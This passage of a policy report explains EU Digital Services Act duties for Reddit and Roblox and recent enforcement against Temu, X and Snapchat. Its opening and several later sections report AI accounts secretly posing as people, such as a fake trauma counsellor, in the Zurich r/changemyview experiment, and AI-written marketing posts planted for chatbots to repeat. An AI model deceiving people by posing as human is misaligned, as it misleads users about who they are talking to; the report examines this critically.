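Only Reddit could have linked the accounts through technical data such as IP addresses and devices. A volunteer moderator sees a username, its public history and the text of the comment, and has little other evidence to judge by if the text is well written and the history looks ordinary.

Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research agreed that the study was unethical, but defended open experiments in the public interest (*A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*). Outsiders need some way to test a platform's defences. The DSA will give approved researchers access to Reddit's data, but not permission to deceive its users.

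### AI-written posts since then

Nobody has a reliable current figure for how much of Reddit is written by AI. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) cites an earlier study that ran a detector over 982,000 posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and estimated that about 2.5 per cent were AI-generated. ChatGPT was released eleven months into that period, so the share was probably higher than 2.5 per cent by the end.

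The share of AI-generated text on Reddit has probably grown since, as it has on the web as a whole. In August 2026, about one in four web pages that an automated crawler could reach had AI-generated text, and that share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025 (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026)). One in four would be a poor guess for Reddit, because the web includes many shops and advertising pages with no moderators.

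People often fail to recognise AI text. In a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants mistook GPT-4o's text for a person's 77 per cent of the time after a five-minute conversation. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

Software detectors also make mistakes. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a test of a free OpenAI detector, built for the much older GPT-2, on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9 per cent of posts by people who were likely to be autistic and 1.5 per cent of posts by Reddit users in general. Some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written, so these are not error rates. But even a small error rate would matter on Reddit, where wrongly flagging 1.5 per cent of 2.2 billion posts and comments would mean 33 million mistakes in half a year.

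Advertisers have a strong motive to post as ordinary users. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini often cite Reddit, so companies plant favourable posts there in the hope that a chatbot will repeat them, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), a critical commentary, estimates that buying about 40 cents' worth of upvotes can lift a post into the range that chatbots quote. The estimate relies on one seller's price of two cents a vote, and some of the votes would not last, because Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day.

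Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, acknowledges that automated accounts have become harder to tell from people. In April 2026 the company announced an "App" label for automated accounts, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*. Reddit asks an account to prove that a person is behind it only when it already suspects that the account is automated. Its updated AI systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views*). Reddit says users' exposure to spam has fallen by 20 per cent, though that figure can only reflect spam it has identified.

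These measures would work better against careless spammers than against something like the Zurich experiment. Someone running an account that poses as a trauma counsellor will not label it as an app, and if Reddit became suspicious, that person could take the check themselves. Checking every user would make it harder to run dozens of accounts, but honest users would lose some of the privacy that brought them to Reddit.

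Reddit has good commercial reason to remove bots, because advertising beside what it calls human conversation brought in $847 million of its $895 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It has less reason to publish an estimate of how many bots it misses. Reddit says in its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to investors, that its ability to identify automated agents could affect how it calculates its daily user numbers.

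### Does the DSA fit a site run by volunteers?

The DSA places duties on the company that provides a service, not on volunteers who help run it. This works well when employees make the moderation decisions, but on Reddit a volunteer who has never met anyone from the company may decide what stays up in a community of millions.

The difficulty is clearest when a volunteer moderator removes a lawful post for breaking a subreddit's own rule. Article 17 entitles users to a statement of reasons when a platform restricts their posts. But Article 3 defines content moderation as activities "undertaken by providers", and a volunteer is not the provider. Reddit could argue that the community decided on the removal and that the subreddit's rules are not part of the company's terms. If so, the user has no right under the DSA to an explanation or an appeal. Otherwise, Reddit must explain a large part of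 its 150 million removals every half-year, at least those that affect users in the EU. No court is known to have settled the question.

There is a reasonable case for leaving volunteer moderators alone. They know their subject and their community's habits better than a distant employee could, and they work for free. If Reddit had to make them write legally sound explanations, many would probably leave, and their communities would close or depend on software. Different rules in different subreddits also give users a choice. Someone who finds r/changemyview too strict can argue elsewhere, which is harder on a platform with a single set of rules.

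But Reddit chose to rely on volunteers, which saves it a great deal of money. It lists this dependence as a business risk in its report to investors. It also controls the software the moderators use and the data that could expose a network of false accounts. If volunteer moderation exempted a platform from the law, any company could avoid its duties by handing the work to its users. Wikipedia, which volunteers also write and moderate, has been designated a very large online platform since 2023, so the EU does not treat volunteer labour as a reason for exemption.

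Moderators can still be liable under other laws for their own actions. In September 2026, Nintendo won a $4.5 million judgment against a moderator of the subreddit r/SwitchPirates, according to a headline by Van der Sar. Such a lawsuit punishes one person but does not improve how Reddit supports or supervises its other moderators.

The extra duties that come with designation suit Reddit better than the rules on individual removals do. Reddit can include volunteer moderation in its systemic risk assessment and examine where it fails, for example in communities with too few moderators or in languages its staff do not read. It can then give those communities better tools or more help from employees without taking over every decision. An auditor could check whether this works by measuring how long illegal posts stay up in subreddits of different sizes.

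Rules Hub will make it harder for Reddit to say that a removal was the community's own decision. A moderator still writes the rule, but Reddit's language model interprets and applies it to each post. Reddit is therefore at least partly responsible when the model misapplies a rule and removes a lawful comment.

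## What Reddit and Roblox must do, duty by duty

Articles 34 to 43 of the DSA will apply to Reddit and Roblox from around the turn of the year. Each company must finish its first risk assessment by then, and an outside auditor must report on its compliance by about the end of 2027. The public may have to wait until the end of March 2028 to read either document.

The Commission has not said how it expects a forum or a game to carry out these duties. Where no source is cited, the examples for Reddit and Roblox therefore apply the legal text to what is known about each service.

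### Risk assessment

Under Article 34, each company must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that arise from the design of its service or from the way people use it. The text published by the Council of the European Union sorts these risks into four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection
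- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must consider how likely and severe each risk is. It must also examine how factors such as its recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and use of data affect those risks.

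Roblox's assessment would have to cover every way an adult can reach a child, because the fourth category includes the protection of minors and Article 34 has no exception for private messages. That means friend requests, any chat that developers build into their own games, and the chat that Roblox restricts by age group. To judge how likely harm is, Roblox would need figures such as the number of adults whom facial age estimation has placed in children's groups.

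Roblox would also have to study how players find experiences. It would need to know how often its recommendations lead children to violent or sexual games, and how many of those games it had labelled as suitable for young players.

Purchases belong in the assessment because the second category includes consumer protection. Roblox could tell the ACM that Article 28 protects children's safety and not their money, but it could not use that argument under Article 34. It would have to examine how fixed packs of Robux, leftover currency and prices not shown in euros affect adults as well as children.

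Slaughter and May expects Reddit's main challenges to be content moderation and the spread of misinformation, since users moderate its communities. Article 34 also requires a company to analyse how "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" of its service affects the risks. The hidden AI accounts in r/changemyview were a clear example of such use. Reddit would have to estimate how many such accounts it fails to detect, which is harder than counting the ones it finds.

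The assessment must take account of regional and linguistic differences, including those specific to one country. Reddit could compare how long threats stay online in Greek, Polish and English subreddits. If they stay up much longer in Greek, an average for the whole site would hide the problem.

Removing too much content is also a risk, because the second category includes the right to freedom of expression. Reddit would therefore need to measure how often its automated enforcement removes lawful posts. Both companies would also have to weigh the effect of age checks on users' privacy.

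After its first risk assessment, each company must do another at least once a year, and before it launches any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The law does not define a critical impact. Reddit would probably need a new assessment before extending Rules Hub, which uses a language model to apply community rules, to all its older subreddits. Roblox would probably need one before letting more age groups chat with each other.

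A company with a risky service can comply with Article 34 if it examines the risks properly. If it doesn't, it can be in breach even without proof that any particular user was harmed. PPC Land notes that the Commission fined Temu in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products.

### Measures to reduce the risks

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a company has found. It lists eleven kinds, including changes to a service's design, faster moderation, tests of recommender systems, age verification and parental controls. A company does not have to adopt all of them, but it cannot ignore any, because its auditor must examine how it decided which measures applied and whether it was right to reject the others.

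The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the audit rules, also requires the auditor to compare how the company dealt with a risk before and after it introduced a measure. Roblox made age checks for chat compulsory worldwide in January 2026, a year before the new duties, so a good comparison would need data from 2025 on contact between adults and children. Without that data, Roblox could show that it had introduced the checks but not how much they had helped.

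Article 35 lets Roblox choose how to address the other risks on its platform. The company could limit friend requests, show prices in euros and keep unrated games from younger players, or choose other measures that are equally effective.

The list of measures includes marking fake images, audio and video that could pass as real, and giving users a way to flag them, but it does not mention AI-written text. On Reddit, labelling deepfakes would not address an invented trauma counsellor who posts only text. The list is not exhaustive, so Reddit would still have to find an effective measure if its assessment identified such accounts as a serious risk. One possibility is better software for spotting accounts that share devices or act together.

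Companies must also consider how each measure affects fundamental rights. This duty and the requirement that measures be proportionate give Reddit a good argument against checking every user's identity to stop fake accounts, but a much weaker one against spending more on moderators.

The companies can also learn from the annual report of the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators. The report covers the most prominent systemic risks and the best ways to reduce them. A company that ignored a method its competitors used successfully would find it harder to argue that its own measures are effective.

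### Orders in a crisis

Article 36 gives the Commission emergency powers when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a large part of it. The Commission can use these powers only if the Board recommends it. It can then order a very large platform to assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, take measures against that contribution, and report back.

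The company chooses the measures itself. After a terrorist attack, for instance, Reddit might limit new uploads in some subreddits to slow the spread of the attacker's video, while Roblox might remove games in which users had recreated the attack. If the Commission thinks the measures don't work, it can require the company to review them.

Article 36 will usually require nothing of either company. When the Commission does issue an order under it, the Commission must publish the order, which must be strictly necessary and can require action for no more than three months. The Commission can extend that period by up to three months if the Board recommends it.

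### The yearly audit

Article 37 requires each company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers any codes of conduct the company has joined and all the duties in Chapter III of the DSA, including the general ones that already apply.

The auditor must therefore decide whether Roblox protects minors well enough under Article 28, the same question the ACM is investigating. The European Commission says auditors should check whether a platform has effective age assurance tools and can detect behaviour intended to harm minors. The auditor's conclusion would not bind the ACM or the Commission, but either could use it as evidence.

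Reddit's auditor will face the unsettled question of whether Article 17, which is also in Chapter III, covers removals by volunteer moderators. If the auditor thinks it does, they could give Reddit a negative conclusion on that duty before any court has considered the question.

For each duty, the auditor gives one of three conclusions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion is a poor guide to how serious the failings are. A company could get the same opinion for a faulty advertising archive as for leaving children exposed to abuse.

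If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company must respond to the recommendations within a month. It can reject a recommendation but must give reasons and describe anything it has done instead to fix a breach.

To keep auditors independent, the rules bar a firm from auditing a company if it sold that company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. The firm must also promise not to sell it such services for 12 months after the audit. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company must give the auditor access to data, staff, premises and computer systems, and help it obtain relevant information from contractors. For both Reddit and Roblox, those contractors would include Persona, which runs their facial age checks.

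But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor bases its criteria on benchmarks that the company supplies. If Roblox set itself a target of placing 90 per cent of users in the correct age group and met it, an auditor who thought the target too low could say so and still conclude "positive with comments". The audit is therefore better at showing whether a company does what it says than whether its targets are high enough.

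### A feed without profiling

Article 38 requires each recommender system to have at least one option that does not rely on profiling. The company does not have to make this option the default.

On Reddit, a feed that chooses posts based on what a user has read or upvoted would involve profiling, while a list of the day's most upvoted posts, the same for everyone, would not. A feed of the newest posts from subreddits the user has joined would probably also comply, because it is based on the user's own choices and doesn't predict anything. If Reddit uses separate systems to recommend posts, communities and notifications, each needs an option without profiling.

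Roblox could offer a list of the most-played experiences or let players browse by type of game. Neither is necessarily safer for children than personal recommendations. A popularity list could show a violent game to a child who had never played anything like it, so Roblox would have to keep its age limits. Applying a fixed age limit uses personal data but does not predict what the player likes, so it should be compatible with Article 38.

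### The public advertising archive

Article 39 requires each company to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements on its service. For each advertisement, the archive must show:

- the content, including the product or brand
- the person or business behind it, and who paid for it if that was someone else
- the dates when it ran
- any groups the advertiser targeted or excluded, and the main criteria used
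- the total number of people it reached, with figures for each member state where it targeted particular groups.

The archive must also include posts that users have declared to be commercial. Companies must keep each advertisement there until a year after it last appeared, and must not include personal data about the people who saw it. If a company removed an advertisement because it was illegal or broke the rules, the company must list the reasons for the removal in the archive instead of the content and the advertiser.

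PPC Land expects the archives to show the targeting and reach of campaigns on both services for the first time. A rival could look up how a company advertises on Reddit, and a journalist could check whether a gambling firm had excluded younger users. The archives would reveal little about the covert marketing Reddit is trying to remove, because a company that secretly pays for favourable comments will not declare them.

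Roblox shows video advertisements and billboards inside its games, some of them sold through outside firms such as Google and Magnite. It shows these ads only to users aged 13 and over. Another firm, SuperAwesome, handles advertising to younger children, which is based on context rather than personal data. All of this advertising would have to appear in the archive, whoever sold it. If a toy company builds a game to promote its products but does not pay Roblox to promote the game, the game is probably not an advertisement under the DSA. It would still belong in the archive if the company declared it as commercial content.

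### Data for regulators and researchers

Under Article 40, the Commission or the ACM can demand any data it needs to check whether a company complies with the DSA. Either can also ask the company to explain how its algorithms work and how it has tested them. The Commission could ask Roblox why its software recommended a certain game to ten-year-olds, or ask Reddit how it decides that an account is a bot.

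Academic researchers can apply for non-public data if their research concerns systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge. CADE's *European Commission adopted Delegated Regulation on data access under Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a Commission-run portal for applications. Researchers can send theirs to the coordinator in their own country for a first check, but the ACM makes the final decision for both Reddit and Roblox.

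The company has 15 days to ask for changes to a request. It can ask only if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest another way to provide useful data, and the ACM then has 15 days to decide.

Researchers could use this route to find out how often adults whom Roblox later banned had first contacted children through friend requests. Studying the age estimates would be harder because Roblox says Persona deletes users' images after processing them, so the company would have none to share. Deleting the images protects children's privacy but prevents researchers from checking old estimates against the original faces.

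Researchers don't need the ACM's approval or a university post to access data that anyone can see on a platform, but they must meet the same conditions on independence, funding and data protection. This access matters more for Reddit, where most discussions are public, than for Roblox, where much of the risk lies in private contact. Even if Reddit keeps restricting what logged-out visitors can read, it will have to give researchers a suitable way to collect publicly accessible posts.

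Researchers may be slow to get access at first. Germany's coordinator had received only eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants had withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land. Eight applications are too few to predict how the ACM will perform, but they suggest that research does not quickly follow once researchers have a right to data.

### Compliance officers and transparency reports

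Article 41 requires each company to set up a compliance team that is independent of the people who run the service. The team's head must be a senior manager who reports directly to the management body, and the company cannot remove that person without the body's approval. At least once a year, the management body must approve the company's plans for dealing with systemic risks.

This prevents executives from claiming that nobody told them about a risk. If Roblox's compliance head warned in writing that developer-built chat let adults reach children, the Commission could later ask what management had done about it. At Reddit, the Dutch subsidiary provides the service in the EU, so its managers appear to have this duty. They can meet it properly only if they have real influence over product decisions made in the United States.

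Article 42 requires a transparency report within two months of the duties taking effect, and then at least every six months. In addition to what smaller platforms must publish, the report must show how many people the company assigns to content moderation for each official EU language, their qualifications, and how accurate its automated systems are in each language. It must also give the number of users in each member state.

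The staffing figures may be the most revealing part of Reddit's report. The article covers people whom the company "dedicates" to moderation, which probably excludes volunteers, so Reddit might have to report very few staff for some languages. Readers could then see where it depends almost entirely on volunteers. Roblox's report will show how many users it has in each country, but the law does not require a breakdown by age, which would help most in judging the risks to children.

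### When each duty falls due

These deadlines assume that the Commission notified both companies on the day of the designation.

| Latest date | What is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | First risk assessment; the other duties begin | Commission and ACM |
| End of February 2027 | First transparency report | The public |
| End of August 2027 | Second transparency report | The public |
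| End of December 2027 | Second risk assessment and first audit report | Commission and ACM |
| End of January 2028 | Response to the auditor, unless the opinion is fully positive | Commission and ACM |
| End of March 2028 | First risk assessment, measures taken, audit report and any response to it | The public |

Article 42 allows the long delay before publication. A company must send its risk assessment to the authorities without undue delay but need not publish it until three months after receiving the audit report. Since the first audit can take until the end of 2027, the public may not see the assessment until 15 months after the company completed it, by which time each company should have finished a second one.

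Reddit and Roblox may publish earlier. They may remove confidential information from the published version, as well as details that would weaken security or harm users, but they must give the complete version to the Commission and the ACM and explain what they removed. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how adults get around Roblox's chat limits would also help those adults.

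### The supervisory fee

Under Article 43, very large platforms and search engines pay for their own supervision. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the calculation. Each year the Commission estimates its costs for the following year and divides them among the designated services:

basic fee = total costs × (service's users × share of the year under the duties) ÷ (sum of users × share of the year for all services)

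The fee cannot exceed 0.05 per cent of the company's worldwide profit in the previous financial year. If the company belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the cap is based on the group's profit. The Commission charges any amount above a company's cap to the companies that have not reached theirs.

The European Commission charged companies a total of €54.8 million in 2025, and all of them paid on time, according to its *Overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission's tasks* (2026). It plans to charge less in 2026, €42.9 million, mainly because it hired staff later than expected in 2025 and had money left over. It wants the equivalent of 270 full-time staff for this work in 2027, up from about 138 in 2025, according to its *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026).

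Reddit and Roblox will owe almost nothing in supervisory fees for 2026, because their duties start on 31 December at the earliest, and their first full fee will be for 2027. The user figures on the European Commission's supervision page add up to roughly 4 billion across all 28 services, of which Reddit has about 1.4 per cent and Roblox 1.2 per cent. If the total charge stayed at €42.9 million, their basic fees would be about €610,000 and €500,000.

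The cap could reduce both amounts. Reddit would need a profit of about €1.2 billion in 2026 to pay its basic fee in full, and Roblox would need about €1 billion. Roblox made a loss in 2025. If it makes another in 2026, it will pay no fee for 2027, and more profitable companies will cover its share. The cap makes sense for a company that cannot afford the fee, but it also exempts a large company that reports a loss because it spends heavily on growth.

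### The court ruling against the fee method

A court has already rejected the way the Commission calculated the fee. To set the 2023 fees, the Commission used estimates from two data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, instead of the user figures companies had reported. It applied the same method to every service and attached a description to each fee decision. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the companies' own numbers and had no legal basis for creating a method in this way.

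On 10 September 2025, the General Court rejected the first argument and accepted the second in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission*. The court held that the Commission could use a common method because companies counted their users in different ways and some of their data was unavailable. But the user count is an essential part of the fee, so the method belonged in a delegated act, a type of EU legislation on which the Commission must consult national experts and which the European Parliament and the Council can block. The Commission bypassed those checks by attaching the method to individual decisions.

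The General Court annulled TikTok's fee decision, and Meta won a parallel case, but neither company got its money back straight away. To avoid leaving the Commission without funds, the Court kept the decisions in effect until the Commission corrected the fault, for up to 12 months after the judgments became final. Both rulings were under appeal in March 2026, so that period had not begun. The European Audiovisual Observatory instead counts the 12 months from the judgments themselves, which would have meant a deadline of September 2026.

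No replacement method is known to have taken effect. MLex's *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change* reported that a proposal was due by the end of June, but the Commission's planning paper of 29 June 2026 still relied on the 2023 regulation. More companies have gone to court, and eleven fee cases were pending in March. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reported that the companies object to the use of group-wide profits as well as to the user counts.

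A new method for counting active users could matter more to Roblox than the fee. The General Court held that "active user" must mean the same thing throughout the DSA, whether the Commission is setting a fee or designating a platform. The new method could therefore put Roblox below the designation threshold or further above it.

### Penalties

If a company intentionally or negligently breaks the DSA, the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The limit is 1 per cent for lesser offences, such as giving the Commission false or incomplete information or refusing an inspection. The Commission can also impose daily penalties to make a company comply with certain orders, such as to supply information or carry out its commitments.

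Reddit's revenue was about $2.2 billion in 2025 and Roblox's about $4.9 billion. On those figures, the maximum penalties would be:

| Penalty | Reddit | Roblox |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the DSA (6 per cent) | $132 million | $294 million |
| False information (1 per cent) | $22 million | $49 million |
| Daily penalty (5 per cent of average daily turnover) | $300,000 a day | $670,000 a day |

These amounts assume that the Commission counts the whole group's revenue, not just that of Reddit's Dutch subsidiary. They will also be out of date by the time the Commission could fine either company for breaking the new duties. Reddit took in $895 million in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual revenue would be nearly $3.6 billion, which would raise the maximum fine to about $215 million.

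Article 76 was almost certainly meant to base the limit on daily penalties on average daily turnover, as Article 52 clearly does for those that national authorities can impose. Peers gives a much higher limit, 5 per cent of annual turnover for each day. The clumsy wording of Article 76, "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", allows that reading. But it would let the Commission charge Roblox $245 million a day, so two days' delay would cost more than the largest possible fine for the breach itself.

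## How the Commission has enforced the same duties: Temu, X and Snapchat

By early November 2026 the Commission had fined three companies for breaking the DSA: the social network X (€120 million in December 2025) and the Chinese marketplaces Temu (€200 million in May 2026) and AliExpress (€550 million in July 2026). The decisions against Temu and X concern risk assessment, advertising archives and researchers' access to data, which will all matter for Reddit and Roblox. The Snapchat case resembles the Roblox one more closely, because it also began with the ACM and concerns children, but the Commission has not yet decided it.

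### Temu's first risk assessment

The Commission designated Temu on 31 May 2024. Temu submitted its first risk assessment that September, shortly before its four-month deadline, and the Commission opened proceedings on 31 October. By then it had made a preliminary analysis of the assessment, Temu's answers to its questions and information from third parties, according to EUbusiness. The consumer group BEUC also complained to the Commission in 2024, and 17 of its members and other organisations took the same complaint to their national authorities, according to BEUC's *Commission’s findings on Temu is a first step*.

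The Commission fined Temu for poorly assessing the risk of illegal products, not for the sale of any particular product. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes three faults. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, such as public reports and product tests. It seriously underestimated how often shoppers in the EU would come across illegal goods. It also failed to properly examine how its recommender systems and the influencers who earn commission by promoting its products could spread those goods.

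To check the second point, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products on Temu as an ordinary customer would. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high risks because they contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Customs and product-safety authorities had also found high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested.

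The press release gives no exact percentages, and the tests covered only selected types of product, so the results do not show what share of all goods on Temu is illegal. But the Commission only had to show that Temu's estimate was much too low, and widespread failures in products as ordinary as chargers are good evidence of that.

Australia's eSafety has shown that the same method would work on Roblox, with test accounts instead of test purchases. Roblox would repeat Temu's first mistake if its risk assessment left out eSafety's results or the German study of its purchase screens. Reddit would do the same if it wrote about fake accounts on social media in general without discussing the Zurich experiment.

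The criticism of the influencer programme could apply more widely than the other two. In *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026), Catalina Goanta of Utrecht University says the Commission had for the first time accepted influencer marketing as a risk factor under Article 34. In her view, a marketplace must show that it controls the consequences of its business even when they occur on other companies' services. If the Commission applied that idea to Roblox, the company would also have to analyse what happens after an adult persuades a child to move to another app.

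Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first risk assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems. The decision did concern that assessment, although the Commission also used an interim report from 2025 as evidence. Temu's defence is weak because the duty to assess risks properly applies from the first report. Reddit and Roblox should not expect the Commission to treat their own first assessments as practice.

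The Commission based the €200 million fine on the nature of the breach, its duration and its gravity in terms of the EU users affected. It called poor risk assessment "a particularly serious infringement". The fine is a poor guide to what Reddit might pay because it exceeds the maximum Reddit could be fined based on its 2025 revenue.

### What Temu has to change

Temu also had to submit a plan for correcting its risk assessment, and the Commission accepted the plan on 26 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) lists the main points. Temu will analyse the risks on its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its precautions reduce them. It will also examine the limits of its content moderation, whether its recommendations spread illegal goods, and how sellers might manipulate its features to promote such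 goods. It has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026.

Several of these points apply to the newly designated platforms. Roblox would need a reliable measure of contact between adults and children to show that its age checks work. On Reddit, the closest equivalent of a seller who manipulates Temu's features is a company that buys upvotes to push a favourable comment up the page.

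On 17 November the Commission preliminarily found that Temu does not do enough about the risks, which is a separate question from how well it assesses them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The findings concern Temu's product checks, content moderation and penalties for traders.

Temu identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk categories but did not prioritise them for physical checks, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). It asked sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products, and often did not check the reports it received or follow up on the results of spot checks. A company can therefore face enforcement if it identifies a risk correctly but does little about it. Roblox would be in that position if it rated contact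 from adults as a high risk but left friend requests open.

The Commission also said that Temu's moderators mainly checked the information in a listing and whether it followed Temu's own terms, rather than whether the product was safe. It added that the number of human moderators had not grown as fast as the number of listings. Roblox could face a similar objection if it relied on a game's description without checking what players could do in the game. Reddit could answer an objection about staff numbers by showing that software had taken over the moderators' work, but it would need evidence that the software works in every language its EU users write in.

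The third criticism is that Temu penalised individual stores rather than the traders behind them. A trader who lost one store could keep selling through others, and could commit many serious violations before Temu suspended any of their stores. The US senators' question about banned users returning to Roblox concerns a similar weakness.

Temu can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms its view, it could fine Temu a second time. The parts of the case on addictive design, recommender systems and researchers' access to data were also still open in May, according to Jahangir. The part on addictive design covers Temu's countdown timers and spin-the-wheel rewards, so a decision on it could help show how the Commission would judge the ways Roblox encourages children to buy.

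### X's advertising archive and its barriers to researchers

The Commission imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million, on X. According to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, X's advertising archive was too opaque and unreliable for researchers and civil-society groups to use it to study potential threats. The Commission also objected to the blue checkmark that X sells to users and to how X treated researchers who wanted public data. Particle.news' *EU Fines X €120 Million Under Digital Services Act Over Transparency Breaches*, a summary of press coverage, divides the fine into €45 million for the checkmark, €40 million for researchers' access and €35 million for the archive.

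The changes X has promised to make help show what was wrong with its advertisement archive. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will improve the search features, make the archive respond faster, publish more information about each advertisement and add an API, which lets researchers' software collect the data automatically. An archive can therefore break the law even if it is open to everyone. Reddit and Roblox will need archives that journalists can search without long waits and that contain complete entries.

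The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers had lost independent access to X's data and faced many obstacles when requesting it. Under its plan, X will screen applications faster, provide the data for free and stop using its terms to prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data (collecting it automatically from the site's pages). This part of the case matters most to Reddit because so much of its content is public. If Reddit's terms or technical barriers kept out researchers who qualify under the DSA, it would have the same problem as X, even if it had good reasons to block commercial scrapers.

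X gave a "verified" checkmark to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who was behind the account, according to PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations*. The Commission considered this deceptive design, which Reddit and Roblox are already banned from using. Reddit could have a similar problem if it marked accounts as human after a check that a bot's owner could easily pass, and so could Roblox if it presented an estimate of a player's age group as certain.

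In an opinion of 15 June 2026, the European Board for Digital Services called X's proposed changes partially adequate but found the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission still accepted the plan in July, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit. The ACM sits on the Board, so it would have a say in any similar plan from Reddit or Roblox, but the Commission could overrule it.

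X can contest the fine in the EU's courts. No judgment on it is known.

TikTok avoided a fine over its own advertising archive. The Commission issued preliminary findings about the archive in May 2025, then accepted binding commitments from TikTok on 5 December, the day it fined X. TikTok promised to show each advertisement in full, including the web addresses it links to, and to update the archive faster, as PubAffairs Bruxelles reports in *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

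It makes sense for a company that receives preliminary findings to offer a full repair. But a platform may see little reason to build a good archive at the start if it can wait for the Commission to object and then promise a better one. Commitments also do not protect a company from fines on matters they do not cover. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025 on several matters, including risk management and advertising transparency, but the Commission kept open a separate part of the case, on illegal products, and fined the company 13 months later.

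### Snapchat: a Dutch case that became a European one

In late August 2025 the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, a Dutch organisation, asked the ACM to act against Snapchat, a messaging and photo-sharing app. It argued that Snapchat did too little to stop people from selling vapes to minors. In September the ACM opened an investigation into whether Snapchat's measures protected minors well enough. The Dutch food and product safety authority, not the ACM, decides whether a particular sale is illegal.

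The Commission sent Snapchat a request for information in October and opened formal proceedings on 26 March 2026. According to the ACM, the Dutch regulator, the Commission had concluded that the risks were systemic and therefore fell under the stricter duties for very large platforms. The ACM's investigation became part of the Commission's, and ACM staff joined the Commission's team.

The new case covers much more than vapes. The Commission is examining Snapchat's age assurance, its privacy and security settings, and whether Snapchat protects minors from people who want to exploit them sexually or recruit them for crimes. It is also examining illegal products and the system for reporting illegal content. The Commission opened proceedings because it suspects a breach in these areas, but it has not concluded that there was one. The investigation has no set end date.

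Roblox could follow the same path, because the ACM is already investigating it. Almost every item on the Snapchat list has a counterpart on Roblox, including errors in age estimation and children's profiles that anyone could see. Roblox could use the list to anticipate the Commission's questions when it prepares its first risk assessment.

The Roblox case differs from the Snapchat case in two ways. Snapchat had been a very large online platform since 2023, so the Commission could apply the rules on systemic risks as soon as it saw a reason to. It cannot apply them to Roblox until the extra duties begin. The ACM's question about Snapchat was also narrow, and the Commission added most of the issues now in the case. The Roblox investigation is already much broader, so the Commission would have less to add by taking it over.

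A merger brings the ACM's knowledge of the case to a larger team with stronger powers, and one decision can cover the whole EU. But it can also delay the result. The answer to the foundation's fairly specific question about vapes now depends on an investigation into most of what Snapchat does for children, and by 6 November 2026 the Commission had not issued preliminary findings. If it took over the Roblox case just as the ACM was about to finish, families might wait years longer for a result.

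### The standard for minors at Meta and TikTok

The Commission has gone further against TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2026 it issued preliminary findings against both companies on minors and addictive design, meaning features that keep people using a service longer than they intended. The Commission lists findings against Meta in April and July, and against TikTok in February, July and November.

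According to Jahangir, the Commission has examined both the harm to users and how the company builds and justifies its risk assessment in the Meta proceedings, as it did with Temu. Reddit and Roblox should therefore expect questions about their reasoning and evidence as well as their safety features.

If the Commission confirms its findings on addictive design, it will have applied the DSA to features that are legal in themselves. Endless feeds and games that reward children for returning every day are legal, but Reddit and Roblox would then have to study how such features affect children, even where every item a child sees is harmless. The findings are still provisional, and Meta and TikTok could persuade the Commission, or later a court, to reject them.

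### No listed case against Reddit or Roblox

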